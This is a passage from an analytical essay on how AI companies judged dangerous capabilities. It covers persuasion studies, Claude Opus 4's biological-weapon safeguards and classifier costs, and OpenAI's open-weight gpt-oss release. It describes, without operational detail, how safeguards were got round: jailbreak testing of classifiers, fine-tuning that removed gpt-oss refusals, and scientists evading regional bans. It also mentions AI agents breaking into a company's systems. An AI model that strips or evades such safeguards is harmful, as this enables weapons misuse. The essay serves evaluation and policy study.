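Critics also say that OpenAI's warning made later ones less believable. This is plausible, but there seems to be no good evidence for it. A researcher could test it by telling some people the GPT-2 story before showing them a new warning, or by comparing trust in AI companies' warnings before and after 2019. No published study appears to have done either. Commentators who bring up GPT-2 to dismiss a newer warning may have been sceptical already.

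Other developers' behaviour in 2019 is slight evidence in the opposite direction. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing its large GPT-2 model. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of its text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. These examples show that some experts took the concern seriously at first, but they are not evidence about public trust years later. A later section covers research measuring how people respond to false alarms in other fields.

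### Persuasion as a tracked capability

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models from low to critical on each risk and could deploy only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and o1 as medium, meaning roughly that they were as persuasive as ordinary human writing.

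In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of its risks needed solutions across society, such as laws requiring labels that show where AI content came from.

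Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its "research categories", the risks it studies without setting thresholds. He thought including persuasion had been one of the old framework's best features. He also thought it hopeless for a developer to defend only against dangers it can already describe in detail.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale.

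Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address persuasion again, though in a weaker form. Its governance framework for European and Californian rules lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but OpenAI sets no tiers for it and calls its approach "exploratory". The company also relies on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised that document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. It admitted that current models don't yet fully follow the new version. Even if they did, that would not show how persuasive a model could be when used by someone who got round the rules.

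### How persuasive models are now

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford. They first published the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later added a follow-up survey.

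In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model arguing for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

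| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

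The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

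When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a long paid conversation with a stranger, which most voters would not do.

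These results only partly support critics of OpenAI's decision. Its framework requires a tracked risk to be measurable, and the experiments show that persuasion is. They also suggest that AI offers something new, since no campaign could hire enough champion debaters to talk to millions of people. But the framework also requires severe harm that is immediate or can't be remedied, and an effect that mostly disappears within months is poor evidence of that. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for not setting a threshold, but much weaker grounds for also dropping persuasion from its research categories, because measuring a capability is far less burdensome than restricting it. OpenAI also made that choice before Hackenburg and colleagues had run their experiments.

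### Why persuasion is hard to classify

A harmful persuasion campaign may leave no identifiable victim. Suppose a chatbot talks to a million voters and changes one vote in 200. That is 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, but nobody could identify them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point, researchers would need about 157,000 people who had used the chatbot and as many who had not. They would also have to rule out other differences between the two groups. A developer that missed a real danger could therefore never find out about the mistake.

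Safeguards are also difficult because persuasion is part of ordinary speech, and the same skill can raise money for a charity, talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or spread one. A safety classifier can't determine from a request for a speech about immigration whether the speaker will be honest about who is behind it. Limiting the length and speed of replies would remove much of the AI's advantage without blocking any opinion, but it would make chatbots less useful for other work, and anyone running a model on their own computers could ignore the limit.

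Broader restrictions would affect small charities and local campaigners, who could gain the most from cheap help with persuasion. Such restrictions would also give the developer power over public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

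## Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice build a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had a written threshold and a long list of test results, and it published many of the scores.

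### A designation without a finding

The threshold was similar to the later CB-1 (significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds), but it covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold and any model the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic therefore had to apply those safeguards even if its tests were inconclusive.

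Anthropic had other reasons for the decision besides the tests. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to be released under ASL-2, the company's baseline safeguards, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to find faults in the first version.

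Anthropic continued to test Opus 4 and said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This option makes a false positive less harmful, but only if the company later determines whether the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a final conclusion about Opus 4.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

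### What the tests found

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability, and a model that passes a rule-in test probably has it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A model can easily pass the rule-out tests but still fail the rule-in tests.

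In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time) scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The system card that Anthropic published with the models gives these results.

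| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Equals or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
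| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing viral DNA that would assemble and escape suppliers' screening | One complete design | None | None |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable level, but not by enough to be reassuring. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages, 25% and 63%. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2, above the acceptable level. The trial would have needed to be larger under the rule that Raman and colleagues proposed for uplift studies.

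The planning trial was also much better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it. The comparison group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the five-times threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

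Other results were mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in threshold on one virology task. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models for three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. But everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. The image questions did not help distinguish the models because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts.

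Anthropic was less cautious about Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. Both of the model's virology scores fell between the two lines, where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic's reasoning was essentially that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in line, clearly weaker than Opus 4, and well inside the acceptable range in the planning trial. But that trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more tests and didn't expect them to change its conclusion. If it made an error in May 2025, a false negative on Sonnet 4 is as possible as a false positive on Opus 4.

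### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic could reasonably act on inconclusive evidence because the safeguards were narrow. The safety classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to block the long sequences of detailed help a novice would need, not single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The classifiers also focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a model's safeguards on nearly any question in a field.

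*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested a classifier of this kind that blocked information about chemical weapons. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic used a different version on Opus 4. It said that by then it had significantly reduced wrongful blocking and that the extra computing was "moderate", but it gave no figures for either.

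Refusals and computing overhead then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that would refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Every exchange goes through a check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more. The system uses less than a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on everything. That large classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older design, so if the older design added 24% to computing, the new one would add roughly 1%. The saving doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

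| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 more than without classifiers | 500 |
| Added computing, as a share of the model's own | 23.7% | Roughly 1%, by the calculation above |

Some users can face a much higher rate of extra refusals than the average over all traffic. Suppose that 2% of requests are about biology or chemistry and that all the extra refusals are among them. An overall rate of 0.38% would then be 19% of those requests, and a rate of 0.05% would be 2.5%. A biologist might find the system with the higher rate close to unusable, even though people who never ask about these subjects wouldn't see any extra refusals.

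ASL-3 also required Anthropic to make its model weights harder to steal, which probably took more effort than the classifiers did. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, because a thief would have to move a very large file. It also blocks unapproved software on staff computers. Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security under the standard, and counted 5.2%, including people in related roles.

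Most of this spending would have been worthwhile even if Opus 4 was useless to a terrorist, because Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect its model weights. Only part of it therefore counts as a cost of over-designation. Because that cost is low compared with the harm of a possible pandemic, Anthropic could justify the designation without thinking that Opus 4 was probably dangerous. These figures can't justify broader filters, though, since a filter that covers most of biology would cost far more.

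### Does the help carry over to a laboratory?

Anthropic accepted that text-based trials were much weaker evidence than real attempts. One reason is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready.

Anthropic had already studied this in a very small 2024 pilot, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to support much of a conclusion either way.

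Hong and colleagues published a much larger trial in February 2026, with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have reduced that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

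The completion rates are imprecise because so few people finished. If the groups were about the same size, four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift in completing the sequence, but its results are consistent with both no uplift and a doubling.

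Small gains on single tasks could also multiply, since an attacker has to complete several in a row. A 1.4-fold uplift on each of three independent tasks would be about a 2.7-fold uplift overall. The completion rates Hong and colleagues reported show no sign of this, but they don't rule it out.

The trial doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4. The threshold was about "significant" help with a whole project, including obtaining materials and releasing the weapon, and nobody had said how large an uplift counts as significant. Volunteers in a study may also give up sooner than someone determined to kill. Anthropic also had to decide nine months before the results came out, when its best evidence was a planning trial in which Opus 4 more than doubled the scores.

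If anything, the trial makes it somewhat more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and that planning trials exaggerate the help a novice would get in the lab. Classifying a model as more dangerous than it is can still be reasonable when the safeguards impose little burden. We can also infer little from the results about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, and no comparable trial of those models seems to have been published.

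### CB-1, CB-2 and a change of definition

By June 2026, Anthropic had replaced the single weapons threshold it applied to Opus 4 with two, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic still applied safeguards against both kinds of weapons, including the broad filters on Fable 5 described in a later section.

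This was much the same choice as in May 2025, but one level higher. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current models. This doesn't settle whether Opus 4 warranted ASL-3, because the ASL-3 threshold concerned help to novices.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's risk report, its models may provide significant uplift to those attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the same evidence might have been enough for a designation under the old wording.

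The new wording is defensible. Any good research assistant significantly helps a well-funded laboratory, so the old definition could eventually have covered every model useful to scientists, which would have made the label uninformative. Whether a model can replace a specialist whom the attackers would otherwise have to recruit is a more specific test, and recruitment is an obstacle for a secret weapons programme.

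But Anthropic raised the threshold when its models were close to the old one, and it decided both how to define the threshold and how to judge the evidence. The Next Web reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so. An outside reviewer could at least say whether the models had crossed the old threshold before the company replaced it.

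### Scientists who got round the controls

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's models for biological research that could support weapons work. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. In each case, someone had evaded the company's ban on use from certain regions.

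| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, with work planned at a military institute | Blocked the grant application; the platform's operator later sent such requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones for weeks |
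| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Allowed it; Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Allowed nearly all of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Allowed nearly all of it |

The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left under ASL-2 in May 2025, and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing. If that is right, the narrow safeguards kept the most capable models out of this work, as intended. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody outside the company can check its assessment.

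The classifiers let the toxin and venom cases through by design, because their purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons. They are not meant to stop trained scientists working on new compounds, however dangerous the compounds are. A program for finding painkillers can also find paralytic agents, so Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access.

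None of these people were novices, so the report isn't evidence that Opus 4 was above the novice threshold. It is better evidence about the limits of the safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days. Refused requests also went to a competitor's model, so Anthropic's filters may have moved some of the risk instead of removing it. If a safeguard prevents less harm than its designers expected, M is lower, and the probability of danger needed to justify the safeguard is higher.

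Anthropic chose these five cases because they were notable. In a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases don't show an imminent threat. The cases also support stricter identity checks and regional limits, which Anthropic already favours.

### When one missing step is enough

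Anthropic's thresholds are defined by a final outcome in which the model has helped someone all the way to a weapon. This biases Anthropic's decisions towards "not crossed", because an evaluator needs evidence about every step to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, and nobody can ethically test the last steps. One step where the model fails or the evidence is missing is enough for the evaluator to deny that the model has crossed it.

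Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and an evaluator is 90% sure that a model gives real help with each. If the five judgements are independent, the evaluator can be only 59% sure that the model helps with all of them. A company that requires 95% certainty before it declares the threshold crossed will, even in good faith, say "not crossed" about a model that probably helps with every step.

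If a model can't help with the step at which nearly all novices fail, its help with the other steps adds little risk, provided attackers have no other way past that step, such as hiring someone or buying a finished material. This argument applies only to the current model, because the next one may be able to help with that step.

In 2025, Anthropic's rule counteracted the tilt by requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before leaving the stronger safeguards off. With Mythos 5, the company declared that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, then added protections at its own discretion. The result was cautious, but Anthropic had not committed in advance to how much evidence would trigger the protections, so outsiders can't tell whether it would do the same under more commercial pressure.

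One proposal is to keep the end-state thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover one bottleneck and have a trigger the company can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would publish in advance what it will do when a model reaches a trigger. Partial evidence would then be a reason to act, and the company would have to explain why if it did nothing.

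Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to define the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4, the next level up, before it trained an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the Opus 4 release that the policy no longer included this commitment. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy openly in October 2024 and that the current version contained thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds were general descriptions, without the detailed warning sign evaluations.

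More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a company sets ten independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off for a harmless model, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Models also quickly exceed fixed warning levels. A trigger based on the virology questions with images would have gone off for Sonnet 3.7 and every stronger model since, and people would soon have stopped paying attention to it.

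Secrecy is another difficulty. Anthropic already withholds some of its biological thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and a public list of the steps at which weapons projects fail, with when AI became able to help with each, would be useful to people trying to build such weapons. A company could share the list with a government body and publish only that a model had reached a warning level, but outsiders would then have to trust that body instead of the company. A company could also rewrite a warning level as easily as Anthropic rewrote CB-2, unless someone else has to approve the change.

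False alarms matter less if each warning level leads to a limited response. Anthropic's virology tasks already work this way in principle, since a score between 50% and 80% leads to more evaluation rather than new filters. A warning level could similarly require a larger uplift trial, closer monitoring or an outside review. If every level required broad filters, each false alarm would burden the company as much as an over-designation, and the company would soon have a reason to set the triggers too high.

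## gpt-oss and the release of open weights

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so that anyone could download, run and modify them. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. After the release, OpenAI could not adjust the safeguards on these models as it learned more about them, the way Anthropic could with Opus 4. It therefore needed stronger evidence beforehand that they were not dangerous.

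### Why a miss costs more when the weights are public

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, ban accounts, add filters and withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models and that OpenAI could not then revoke access or add safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

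A model's refusals of dangerous requests give little protection once its developer publishes the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it less capable. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from the training data, but this seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology.

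A developer can test a model only with the methods available at the time, but attackers can also use methods that people invent later. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and a more capable version, GLM-5.3, in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from further training. Most attackers lack Z.ai's skill and computing power, but they can keep trying for years.

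Suppose wrongly restricting a model does 10 units of harm, and missing a dangerous capability does 100 if the company hosts the model and 400 if it publishes the weights. By the earlier formula, the company should restrict the hosted model if the probability of danger is above about 9%, but withhold the weights if it is above about 2.4%.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They did not train the model for AI self-improvement, because they thought it was far from the High threshold and that extra training would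 change little.

The results in biology were mixed.

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | gpt-oss-120b after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological weapons | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average of 40% | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Consensus answers, 80% | Below |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
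| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, it scored three percentage points below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had classified as below High. Without hints, both models failed every simulated attack on a computer network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but defenders of a live system would probably notice.

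In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two did about equally well on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the harmful training.

This was much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, but it did not establish an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker could do better. The test on unpublished protocols took its expert baseline from just 12 people and had only 52 questions, so a score near that baseline has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

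### What the reviewers criticised

Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the tests, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations, was not satisfied with the response to one of its urgent ones, that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could therefore see that the model scored below experts on laboratory protocols, but they could not tell what score would have changed the decision.

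The test on published protocols mattered a lot because, as METR pointed out, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten experts. Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop it from the criteria because it was an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, which was reasonable because the other tests alone would have left a large gap.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below High. OpenAI could monitor and withdraw o3, so a higher chance of a false negative was acceptable in that decision than for an open-weight model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than it would a hosted model, but it did not publish a stricter threshold or an estimate of the remaining probability that the model was dangerous.

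METR's review was also narrow. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a biology start-up that might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

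### The value of waiting

Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Everyone learns at the end of the first period whether it is. If the model is dangerous, publishing its weights causes a loss of 400. Hosting it causes a loss of 100, because the company can withdraw it after the first period.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
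|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − 5% × 400 | 0 |
| Wait, then release if the model is safe | 95% × 10 | 9.5 |
| Host it now, and continue if it is safe | 10 − 5% × 100 + 95% × 10 | 14.5 |

A company that thinks it must publish now or never will value both choices at 0. It overlooks the option of waiting, which is worth 9.5 because the company can use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher (1974) described this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a paper on whether to develop natural areas that nobody could later restore. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should demand a higher return from an irreversible step, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

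In the example, publishing now is better than never publishing if the probability of danger is below 5%, but better than waiting only if the probability is below about 2.6%. Hosting is better than waiting if the probability is below 10%. Above that, the expected loss in the first period is greater than the benefit.

The assumption that everyone learns the truth after one period is optimistic. If there is only a 50% chance of learning it, waiting is worth 4.75, because a company that is still uncertain should not risk a loss of 400 for a benefit of 10. Waiting is worth nothing if nobody uses the time to find out more. Hosting has an advantage because the company can learn from how people use the model.

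### Losses from withholding

Withholding a model can also cause irreversible losses. Researchers may abandon projects that need the weights, and patients may go without a tool that a clinic could have run on its own computers. AISI points out that open models let users keep their data private, that providers can't change or discontinue a downloaded copy, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

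Users may also switch to another supplier and not return. By August 2026 this was a realistic worry for companies selling closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic a lot of money. If users who switch choose a model with weaker safeguards, the original supplier's caution may even increase misuse.

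These losses reduce the value of waiting. At a 5% probability of danger, waiting is worth 4.75 instead of 9.5 if half the benefit in the second period disappears because users have left. That is still better than publishing, but at a 2% probability, publishing is worth 12 and waiting only 4.9.

Hosting a model avoids some of these losses, but users still lose the benefits that require having the weights. If the probability of danger is 5%, open weights would need to provide about 73% more benefit than a hosted model to make up for the greater risk. At 1%, they would need to provide only about 15% more. The case for open release is therefore good when the chance of danger is small and much of the benefit comes from being able to modify the model.

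Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the article replies that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business is built on sharing open models, but the example is still evidence that they help defenders.

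### When comparable open models already exist

OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger because attackers already had similar models. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the retrained gpt-oss-120b. If existing models would let attackers cause 90% of the harm in the example above anyway, the loss from publishing falls from 400 to 40, and publishing is worth 18 instead of 0.

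The evidence for this claim was fairly good. In the SecureBio tests, the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, then the main open model for comparison. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing and narrowed the gap. OpenAI had not given the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives gpt-oss-120b a lower general capability score (140.8) than DeepSeek R1 (142.2) or Qwen 3 Thinking (145.8), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

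Test scores may not capture everything that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that one model might be easier to retrain than another, or make fewer false claims. They also warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical even if no single release advanced much. A similar problem arose with GPT-2, when OpenAI compared each version with the previous one.

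Epoch AI's scores suggest how this could happen. The top score among open models in its data rose from 145.8 in July 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, in four steps of less than two points each. The developer of each new leader could have said its model was only slightly better than what was already available. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 passed o3, the model OpenAI had used as a reference for "below High". The index measures general ability, not skill with biological weapons, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K2.5 was near the biological threshold. But the gradual rise suggests that developers should compare each open model with a fixed threshold as well as with its rivals.

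### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026, open models were months behind the best closed models. The estimates below come from AISI's study and *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research on the subject.

| Source | Ability | Period or date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
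| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. But the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI could not predict whether open models would soon match them. Epoch AI's later estimate of the gap is slightly longer, which may reflect those advances or just different tests.

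AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, the model outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. It also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

The lag between closed and open models limits how much harm a company can prevent by restricting a closed model. Suppose an unrestricted dangerous model would cause a loss of 10 a month. If no open model could match it for two years, restricting it would prevent a loss of 240. If an open model matched it after five months, restricting it would prevent a loss of only 50. If wrongly designating a safe model as dangerous causes a loss of 5, the restriction is justified when the probability of danger is above about 2% in the first case and 9% in the second.

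The threshold rises like this only if the company takes the whole loss of 5 at the start, for example by delaying a release. The losses from filters build up month by month, and the company can remove the filters when an open model catches up. A shorter lag reduces both the losses and the benefits, so the threshold barely changes. A short lag is therefore a better argument against long delays than against filters.

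Defenders can also use the lag to prepare, which AISI considers one of the main reasons it matters. If they use a restricted model to fix half of the relevant flaws in those five months, losses over the remaining 19 months fall from 10 a month to 5. That prevents another 95 in losses, almost twice what the restriction prevented directly. AISI tested only cyber capabilities, and a delay of a few months might help much less against biological weapons.

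Defenders also have to get their fixes to users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

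## GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and cyber capability

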